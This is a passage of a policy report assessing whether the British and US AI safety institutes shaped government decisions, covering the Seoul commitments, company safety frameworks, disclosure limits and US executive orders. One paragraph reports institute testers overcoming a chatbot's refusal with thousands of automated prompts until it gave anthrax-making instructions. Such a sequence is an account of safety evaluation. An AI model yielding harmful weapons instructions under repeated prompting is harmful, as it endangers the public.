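The companies' commitments name no categories of risk. They do mention methods the institute used, such as outside evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But these ideas had other sources. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says that METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023 and that the first such policy appeared that September, before the institute opened. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic account of British AI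 policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from existing policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said on the day that the commitments would spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework" her company had adopted. The overlap with the institute's tests is graded "match only".

There is better evidence that the institute contributed through the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute provided its secretariat, and an interim version came out the week before the summit. Ministers noted the report in their statement and resolved to support further ones, so the institute's contribution to the evidence in front of them is on record. However, they did not cite the report as their reason for singling out weapons and loss of oversight, and running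 a secretariat is different from deciding what the scientists conclude.

### How many companies kept the promise

An earlier agreement gave grounds for doubt from the start. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the institute that access. The institute was more positive in May, when it wrote of "real engagement" from leading companies.

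The deadline for the Seoul frameworks was the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Three days before the summit, the British government added more organisations to its list of signatories, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counts four later signatories, which makes 20 in all.

Independent counts differ because they measure different things. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, asked whether the original 16 had fulfilled every part of the promise by the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, records only whether a company has published a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) applies much the same test to all 20. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments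 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covers only eight prominent companies, two of which never signed, and relies partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Source | Date | Signatories covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | 19 February 2025 | Original 16 | Ten had not fulfilled every part; highest grade B- |
| METR, earlier list | Undated | 20 | 11 had published, one of them only a draft |
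| *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* | November 2025 | 20 | Eight had not published |
| Future of Life Institute | November 2025 | Six | All six had published |
| METR | December 2025 | 20 | 12 had published |

The sources disagree mainly about the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute counts it as having published a framework, while METR's list and the paper on China do not. METR also excludes IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

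On METR's stricter count, ten of the original 16 signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, at least ten months after the summit set as the deadline. Three of the ten, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks when they signed. The other seven first published one after making the promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of all such frameworks in 2025. The timing suggests that the Seoul deadline had some effect, although companies were also preparing for European rules.

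Publishing a safety framework was the easiest part of the Seoul commitments. METR found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in nine of the 12 frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though they allowed that this may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. By July 2026 several companies had published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute still judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

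The governments could not enforce the promise, and few outsiders seemed to be checking at the time whether companies kept it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the commitments but complained that people paid "almost no attention" to the content of existing company policies or whether the companies followed them. The later counts have partly addressed that complaint, but most come from non-profits.

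### Whether governments ever agreed thresholds

Companies still set their own thresholds, and these differ even for the same danger. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help to novices making known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's equivalent depended on how much expected harm a model would add "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's. Shared thresholds would have removed that problem, which is why the work Ilott and Leung described mattered.

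The ministers' plan makes it believable that this work on thresholds was under way in November 2024. The institute was also about to hold a conference where developers could compare their safety policies. But the available evidence suggests that governments did not go on to agree any thresholds.

In late 2025, METR compared the company thresholds with the relevant rules in California and the EU, both of which leave developers to define the thresholds themselves. If governments had agreed on specific thresholds in Paris that February, they would probably appear in such a comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks still varied substantially in their thresholds and typically had no explicit quantitative ones. None of the four guardrails that Burnham proposed for his Manchester Compact in November 2026 includes a specific threshold.

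This evidence is indirect, especially for the 2026 India summit. The final texts of the two summits would be a better test. So far, no public record links the institute's work to a threshold that governments adopted.

### The commitments as a model for law

A voluntary promise can still change public policy if legislators later copy it. In the British press release, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. If legislators did copy the commitments, the institute could fairly say that its work on them mattered more than the uneven compliance suggests.

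California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies at Seoul had promised almost the same thing, a published framework with thresholds for severe risks. The important difference is that California made following the framework a legal duty.

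California's law closely resembles the Seoul commitments, but METR does not say that the state's legislators took the idea from Seoul. They could have taken it directly from the policies Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, which also inspired the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues write that new legislation increasingly treats company frameworks as a way of holding developers to account, which is consistent with either explanation. The example therefore counts as match only. A bill analysis or a sponsor's speech that cited the Seoul commitments would show that they had influenced the law.

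Even then, the credit would belong first to the British and South Korean governments. The institute would still need evidence that its staff had helped write the commitments.

The commitments have not led to a law in Britain. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary rules were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

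## Private briefings, and what outside reviewers say

The companies and ministers at Seoul published what they agreed, so outsiders can check the institute's account against the texts. Much of the institute's work inside government produces no published text. In the 2025 review, Beaumont wrote that it had run "multiple exercises and briefings with national security partners and across government". The same month, the UK AI Security Institute said it had so far "primarily shared" its results inside government and with AI companies.

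Beaumont wrote that the exercises "ensure that the UK is not caught off guard when the frontier shifts". The institute has security expertise, so it is easy to believe that it held exercises for officials. It is harder to tell whether they left Britain better prepared, because Beaumont gave no example of a change that followed.

### What would be public if the claim were true

An exercise usually produces paperwork, including a scenario, a list of participants and a report on what went wrong. The report matters most because it connects the exercise to the changes officials recommended afterwards. Departments sometimes publish these reports, though often late. The British government rehearsed for a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but didn't publish the report until 2020.

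Traces of a private briefing could also appear in a department's annual report, which describes its main risks and what officials did about them. Or they could appear in evidence to a parliamentary committee, where MPs can ask a named official what changed. Anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but several of its exemptions could cover the institute's briefings.

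| Section of the Act | What a department may withhold | Likely use for the institute's work | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about listed security bodies, including MI5 and GCHQ | Briefings with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Other information, where national security requires secrecy | Details of dangerous capabilities | Yes |
| 27 | Information that would harm foreign relations | Exchanges with the US institute | Yes |
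| 35 | Information about how the government forms policy | Advice to ministers on a bill | Yes |
| 41 | Information that someone supplied in confidence | Developers' unpublished model details | Not under the Act itself |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercially sensitive information | Flaws in a company's safeguards | Yes |

Section 23 is the hardest exemption to overcome. It also lets a department refuse to confirm or deny that it holds any information. But it covers only the bodies Parliament listed, and Beaumont did not name the institute's partners. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* names one, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. The laboratory is not on the section 23 list, so a department that wanted to withhold information about the laboratory's joint work with the institute would usually need another exemption,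 and would have to weigh the public interest.

Once ministers have decided on a policy, a department can no longer use Section 35, the exemption for policy formation, to withhold statistics that informed the decision. Test scores might count as such statistics, although the department could still argue that releasing them would endanger national security.

These exemptions are a good reason for the institute to keep its scenarios and findings secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of exercises or the names of the departments that took part, since an attacker would learn very little from either.

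### What the government has released

DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 gives the most formal account of the institute's work in 2025. In it, DSIT (2026) called publishing the Trends Report "a key achievement this year". Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, described the institute as the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. He cited its model tests, the Trends Report, its access agreements with the major developers, its growth in technical staff and its Inspect software's standing as an international reference point for AI evaluation.

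All of these are activities or outputs except the last, which is about the institute's standing among other testers. Mian did not mention any policy that the institute had changed.

DSIT's performance measures don't show whether the institute shaped policy. The department placed the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust", which also covers online safety and cyber security. It tracks that outcome only by the share of British adults who say they came across potentially harmful online content or behaviour in the previous four weeks. Ofcom's survey put this share at 66% in summer 2025, down from 68% a year earlier. The institute could do excellent work on biological weapons or loss of control without changing this figure, which could also fall for unrelated reasons.

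DSIT acknowledged it was revising its indicators to fit its new priorities. It had also set outcomes for April to December 2025 in an unpublished internal plan, so outsiders cannot check whether the plan gave the institute a goal for policy.

DSIT reported effects for some of its other AI projects. It credited Consult, a tool that analyses responses to public consultations, with saving £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours across three consultations. Staff hours are much easier to count than better decisions, but DSIT could have reported how many departments revised a crisis plan after an exercise as a reasonable first measure.

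Exercises appear elsewhere in the annual report. One of the department's principal risks was that a lack of tested plans would slow its response to a major incident. DSIT listed "planning and running Lead Government Department exercises" among the steps it took during the year, and it lowered the risk's impact rating from high to medium. The entry does not mention the institute or AI. These may have been some of the exercises Beaumont meant, or they may have covered something else, such as a phone network failure. The entry on spotting new technology trends describes arrangements for departments to sort through warning signs and agree on action, but it does not name the institute either.

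Ministers have been just as general in Parliament. On 5 March 2026 Narayan answered a question about the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI by citing the institute's work with "the national security community", according to Westminster Brief. In April an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Westminster Brief quotes Narayan as replying that the institute's role was to build evidence "to inform government decision making". Both answers describe the institute's job without giving an example of a decision it informed.

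The government was much more open about the 2026 cyber hackathons that Narayan cited in his October speech. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran them with the NCSC and the institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, teams searched nine departments' public code. Other defences already guarded against some of the flaws they found, but some flaws were "zero days", which nobody responsible for the code had known about.

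*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the official account by DSIT and NCSC, mentions the institute's evaluations when explaining the background to the pilot. This links the institute to the work more closely than Narayan's speech did, and the institute's part in the pilot counts as a recorded contribution. The account does not show what the institute's staff did during the hackathons, or whether the pilot would have gone ahead without them.

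The pilot took place after the period Beaumont's review covers, so it is not evidence for his exercises. But it shows that the government can publish a date, a method and a result for joint work with a security agency. The material was less sensitive than a simulated attack would be, because the code was already public and staff had fixed the most serious exploitable flaws. Burnham's decision to publish the institute's November letter was another exception to the usual secrecy.

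The claim that the exercises left Britain better prepared is graded "no public trace". The claim about private sharing is easier to believe, since the ministers' April letter used an estimate that the institute had not yet explained publicly.

The evidence on preparedness could improve if the institute's new work with the NCSC on AI-agent incidents leads to a published plan that lists the earlier exercises it drew on.

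### MPs and auditors

Parliament can question the institute directly, but arranging a meeting has not always been easy. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chaired the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet the institute had gone almost two months without confirmation. The institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He said the evidence was central to an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. He complained about accountability and did not criticise the institute's tests.

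In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, probably Byrne's committee renamed after the summer's reorganisation of departments, published *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs took evidence from developers and from former employees who questioned the industry's safety culture. They praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but wanted a separate regulator with legal powers.

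The MPs praised the institute's technical skill, but their proposals would make its influence easier to check. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the institute to supply technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result. The MPs also said that companies, the public and Parliament were entitled to know who set the limits and on what evidence. If ministers had to publish the evidence behind each limit, a private briefing would leave at least some public record.

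In an earlier inquiry, in 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused. By July 2026 DSIT was reporting access agreements with all the major developers, so the institute had made progress on this, at least until the September dispute.

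In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the current chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly enough before release. She told him she intended to publish his reply. A reply that relied on the institute's findings would be useful evidence because it would connect those findings to a judgement by ministers.

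The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, is well placed to go further because it has a legal right to see departments' documents, including many that the public cannot. Its *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) covers the department's finances and risks, including a £735.5 million underspend. In its value-for-money studies, the NAO examines whether a particular body or programme achieved its purpose. By law it cannot question whether a policy was a good one, but in a study of the institute it could examine which officials received briefings, whether the institute's evidence reached the people who needed it, and what they did with it.

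### Journalists, researchers and a former prime minister

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, gave the institute its warmest recent review in Tech Policy Press in November 2026, calling it "highly effective". They cited the vulnerabilities it had found in models, the spread of its software and its success in hiring technical staff on government pay. These reasons concern the institute's technical quality and capacity, and none shows that it changed a minister's decision.

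Their article is an outside opinion, but much of it rests on the institute's and the government's own accounts. They cited DSIT's annual report for the "dozens of vulnerabilities" the institute had found, and Beaumont had used the same phrase in his review seven months before DSIT published the report. Their evidence for the software came from the institute, and their evidence for hiring from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment and is independent of the institute.

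Cavanaugh and Camilleri made one claim about influence on governments. They wrote that ten other countries had set up similar bodies "partly in recognition of this success", citing the UK government's press release from the Seoul summit in May 2024. The institute was then about six months old, and much of the work they praised probably came later. The other countries could hardly have been responding to that later work, though they may well have copied the idea of a British institute.

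New York Times journalists saw the institute's work firsthand. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the Indian Express' republication of their report, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it provided them. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that developers try to fix the problems it finds and then report back. The report is good independent evidence of the team's technical skill, but Davies is a current member of staff, so his account of what developers do afterwards is not independent.

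The newspaper also called the institute a "blueprint for other governments" and noted that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled the British approach. A resemblance alone would count as "match only". The newspaper also quotes Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Sunak is a former official speaking on the record, but he was defending his own project and explaining why such an institute should exist, rather than describing a decision it had changed.

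Mint's *AI oversight* praises the British institute's £240 million in funding, which DSIT's annual report appears to spread over the four years from 2026–27. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was worried by the British institute's change of name in 2025 and warned that AI companies' models could themselves create security risks if governments used them for defence. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House magazine in October 2026, Taylor asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

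None of these reviewers measured the institute's effect on policy. To do that, they would have had to compare government decisions before and after the institute's advice, or interview the officials who received it. They had good reason to concentrate on testing, which they could observe or look up, but their praise for the tests does not show that ministers acted on the results.

### Why test results are not enough for policy

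The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, has warned against basing policy on model evaluations alone. Evaluators test a model under conditions they choose. A model that passes every test can still cause harm in an untested product, because harm also depends on what a company builds with the model, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

The UK institute has been frank about similar limits. In its first year it wrote that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to act as a certification that a system is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It gave several reasons:

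- Automated tests do not mirror how people really use a model, so evaluators should not draw strong conclusions from them alone.
- Human experts explore a model more naturally, but they usually try each scenario only once.
- Users may later find ways to get more out of a model than the testers managed, for instance by connecting it to other software.
- A low score in one area of cyber security does not show that the model is weak in another.

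The institute also planned to test in stages, because developers often allow little time before a release. Quick automated tests would take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and worrying results would lead to deeper tests that could take several more weeks. The risk is that the quick tests miss a dangerous ability and nobody orders the longer ones.

Evaluation has improved since then, but the basic difficulty remains. Officials at DSIT and NCSC wrote in the June 2026 account of the hackathons that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". They ran the pilot partly to find out what happened outside the laboratory. In doing so, they treated the test results as a reason to look further, which is close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends.

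How much these limits matter depends on what ministers use the results for. In April, Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to strengthen ordinary cyber defences, advice that would have done little harm even if the institute had overestimated Mythos. Using a test to justify leaving a model alone would be much riskier, because it would require something close to the safety certificate that the institute says it cannot give. Lloyd defended the voluntary system by citing the number of models tested, but that number does not show whether the models were safe.

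Misstatements of the institute's findings are harder to detect when they come from private briefings. Readers could compare Kendall and Jarvis's public letter with the institute's own post and notice that the letter misstated the finding. If a minister misunderstands a confidential briefing in the same way, only the people who attended can correct the mistake.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has also criticised what ministers later proposed. Its public policy lead, Nuala Polo, said that Narayan's October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services and not to AI companies. Any evidence that the UK AI institute persuaded ministers to act can therefore matter less than its supporters hope,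 because ministers had so far committed to very little.

### The US institute

Outside comparisons of the two institutes have mostly been about money. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that others have cited the British institute as a world leader and, like The New York Times, contrasts the two budgets. Neither outlet measured whether the US institute's work changed a policy. A small budget does not rule that out, because a few well-placed experts can influence a president's staff cheaply if the staff listen to them.

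The best evidence that policymakers might be listening to the institutes is weak. Anonymous former officials told the AP about informal reports to the White House, but they did not describe any decision that resulted from those reports.

That channel would also be hard to investigate. Americans can request NIST's records under the US Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material, companies' confidential information and internal advice given before a decision. The Act does not cover the President's immediate staff. The public can't request their records until five years after the president leaves office, and some will stay closed for longer.

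Congress could get answers sooner, and from much better sources than anonymous accounts. The Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, has a legal right to inspect agency records and could ask the Commerce Department what the institute told the White House and when. Members of Congress could also question the institute's leaders at a public hearing.

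## American presidential policy that names the US institute

Presidents Biden and Trump have both assigned work to the US institute in published policy, and its officials mention those assignments when describing its role in national decisions. But according to published accounts of the policy texts, none cites any of the institute's findings as a reason for a presidential decision.

### Commerce's account of the first year

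The Commerce Department made its fullest claim on 30 October 2024, a year after Biden signed his executive order on AI. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* quotes Raimondo as saying that the department had spent the year "building a national AI safety institute" and working with allies "to write the rules of the road on AI". It lists agreements with leading developers, new guidance and a completed pre-deployment test of one new model. It also says that a national security memorandum from the previous week had made the institute "the center of the whole-of-government approach" to testing advanced models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) uses the same phrase and calls the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute.

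Nearly everything on Commerce's list is activity or output. The department described the institute's risk frameworks as voluntary, so "rules of the road" overstated their force. The list included one compulsory measure, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but Biden had ordered it before the institute existed.

NIST wrote in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that President Trump's AI Action Plan had "tasked" the institute with helping to protect American companies from AI security risks. It also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of tests the institute ran with its British counterpart, and that both companies had described the improvements publicly. If so, the institute had a documented effect on two companies, but not on government policy.

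### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

The institute cannot have shaped Biden's order, because Raimondo announced its creation a few days after he signed it. In her speech, which the Commerce Department published, she welcomed the launch of the British institute and said the United States would create its own. The order's main sections on testing (Federal Register, 2023) assign the work to the Commerce Secretary "acting through" the director of NIST. NIST was to write red-teaming guidelines and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cyber security and biology. NIST later described the institute as established "at President Biden's direction" in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

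The order came closer than any later text to giving the institute's technical work legal consequences. Until Commerce defined which models were covered, the reporting duty applied to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to report how these models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. If the arrangement had lasted, the people writing that guidance would have influenced what companies had to measure and disclose.

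Biden signed the national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, to carry out another section of the order. It gave the institute several jobs:

- It was to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" for the government, in words that a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024). The AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy, says this covered cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the Department of Energy took nuclear ones.
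- It became the "primary United States Government point of contact" for AI developers, as the law firm Fenwick reported in Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024).
- It had until 22 April 2025 to issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*.
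- It was to set benchmarks and act as the main channel for recommendations on reducing risk, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*.

These are substantial responsibilities for an institute less than a year old. But a president who asks an institute to test models has decided, before seeing any results, that somebody should test them.

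The White House said it chose the institute because Americans needed to know when they could trust AI systems, and the institute had "technical experts who understand this quickly evolving technology", according to a fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project. This reason relies on the staff's expertise and does not mention any of their findings. The institute had few results to cite, since a week later Commerce mentioned only one completed pre-deployment test.

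The institute's officials may well have helped to draft the memorandum, as agencies often do when a president is about to give them work. An account from someone involved in the drafting could document that contribution, but for now the public record shows only that the memorandum gives the institute a role.

### Revocation and the first renaming

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database CounselStack. His party had promised this during the campaign. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the 2024 Republican platform's complaints that Biden's order "hinders AI innovation" and imposed "radical left-wing ideas", neither of which was about the institute's test results.

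Later that month Trump told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write an action plan on AI, according to the Federal Register (2025). The review presumably covered the 2024 memorandum, because Biden had issued it to carry out part of that order. It is unclear whether the memorandum still has any force. AGORA, a database of policy documents, marks the order as "now defunct" (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*), but in July 2026 it still listed the memorandum as enacted (*National Security Memorandum on AI*). That listing is weak evidence that the memorandum remains in force, since the database's editors could have missed a quiet withdrawal.

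The institute stayed open after the revocation, and Lutnick renamed it more than four months later. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, published by ASME, a society of mechanical engineers. If he meant the institute's own standards, it is hard to see whom they had limited, because they were voluntary. He then gave the renamed institute many of its old jobs. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's "core mission" had continued and credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. He did not credit the institute's results, although as a supporter he had good reason to mention them if he thought they had saved it.

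### The AI Action Plan

The review's other product, the AI Action Plan, appeared in July 2025. It is a set of recommendations, so each agency has to decide how to carry out its part. NIST's statement that Trump "tasked" the institute through the plan is therefore a fair description of the institute's role, but it is not evidence of who wrote that part of the plan or why.

The plan's effect on one of NIST's projects is better documented. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium alongside the institute, in which companies, universities and other organisations could advise on how to measure AI safety. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the plan recommended that the consortium work on measurement that would "promote the development of AI". In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and changed its scope, giving the recommendation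 as the reason.

In this case the White House influenced NIST, and NIST acknowledged it publicly. There is no similar record of NIST influencing the White House. FedScoop noted that the consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the people who drafted the plan used any of the consortium's work.

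### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order much closer to the institute's expertise. It asked developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and it ruled out compulsory licensing.

The executive order gave other agencies the leading roles. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme and had to consult NIST's director, among others. The agencies also had to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.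 Neither summary mentions a task for the institute.

Trump's order gave an intelligence agency the job of deciding which models are dangerous enough for special treatment, which is probably the most important judgement in the scheme. This did not necessarily take work away from the institute, because Biden's memorandum had assigned it only unclassified testing.

Reports of the order credit AI companies with prompting it. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), a republished NPR report, says that Anthropic caused alarm in Washington in April when it limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. British ministers responded to the same model by citing their own institute's test within eight days of Anthropic's announcement. The American reports mention no equivalent finding by the US institute.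 Its staff may have tested Mythos and briefed the White House privately, but the public record would not show that influence.

In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for the order, then abruptly cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The draft had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model, and Mondaq describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. Test results could have strengthened the case for a longer review, but no public account mentions anyone using them to argue for one.

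### The decisions of autumn 2026

The institute's latest name follows from Trump's government-wide September order on the term "super intelligence", which left existing regulations, contracts and grants unchanged (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The Pentagon renamed its AI office on 13 November, and under guidance for the Marine Corps, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*). The same day, the Homeland Security Secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" while asking about a nationwide halt to flights (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The institute's new name is not evidence of its standing. The 2025 change was different because Lutnick used it to announce new priorities for the institute.

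On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House accord. In its report on the signing, the Associated Press (AP) said the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In November the AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Neither report describes a role for the institute in the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators.

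Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. ExecutiveGov names members from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Trump asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks, according to the Associated Press. The council could still ask the institute for evidence, and if it cites any in a published report, that would show the President's advisers using the institute's work and crediting it. Sacks, who opposed the May draft, now sits on Trump's technology advisory council, which appears to be the same body.

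The institute's recent informal reporting to the White House could make its findings more influential or less independent. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought working more closely with the White House could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money.

### What survived the change of administration

A new administration that distrusts its predecessor's work has to decide what to keep, so the transition is a natural test of the institute's value. This table compares the institute's jobs at the end of Biden's term with those listed on NIST's website in late November 2026.

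| Job | Late 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Government's primary point of contact | Industry's primary point of contact |
| Voluntary, unclassified testing | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | The same risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones |
| Guidance for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Work with security agencies | Yes | Yes |
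| Recommendations on reducing risk | Main channel for them | Not listed |
| Work abroad | Shared or compatible tests with other institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Assessing rival countries' models | Not among the reported tasks | Listed, including checks for hidden backdoors |

The institute kept its main technical work, even though Trump's officials had political reasons to close an institute that Biden's administration had created and had already scrapped the order behind it. This is the strongest argument that its record mattered. By June 2025, Trump's officials also had more of its work to judge than Biden had when he signed the memorandum. They may have read its test results and decided that the country needed more of them.

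Their public reasons were different, though. Lutnick wanted to help American companies innovate while keeping their systems "secure to our national security standards". In June 2025, Commerce listed the institute's role as industry's contact point before its individual tasks, according to the list reproduced by SSTI, an organisation that covers innovation policy. That role is valuable to companies whether or not the institute's tests are good, because they would otherwise have to deal with several security agencies separately. By August 2026, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

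Competition with China explains the clearest addition, assessing rival countries' models. It also fits the institute's new instructions for its work abroad, which include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Commerce cited no earlier finding that had persuaded it to add either task.

The reasons officials gave therefore point more to industry demand and competition with China than to the institute's record. The institute's survival under two very different presidents is good evidence that it was useful, but it could have been useful to both without changing either president's mind. The list of tasks does, however, clearly show the new administration's effect on the institute.

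### Money and a basis in statute

The institute's responsibilities have been large for its budget of about $10 million a year. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House subcommittee that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His statement is weak evidence of influence, since almost any small agency would benefit from more money. Congressman Jay Obernolte said the institute probably needed close to $100 million a year.

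In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called the government's current capacity "insufficient" for extreme risks from frontier AI. It proposed an enlarged institute with its own high-security computing facilities.

The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. The Associated Press reports that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the institute's acting director. Without a permanent director, the institute has nobody whose main job is to argue for its findings when agencies disagree, as they did over the June order.

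Obernolte has sponsored a bill to write the institute into law. At present, a Commerce Secretary can rename it or change its purpose by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. A law setting out its duties would make that harder, although Congress would still have to fund it every year. FedScoop also reports that senators from both parties have revived a wider bill on AI standards, which would set up testbeds and a prize competition.

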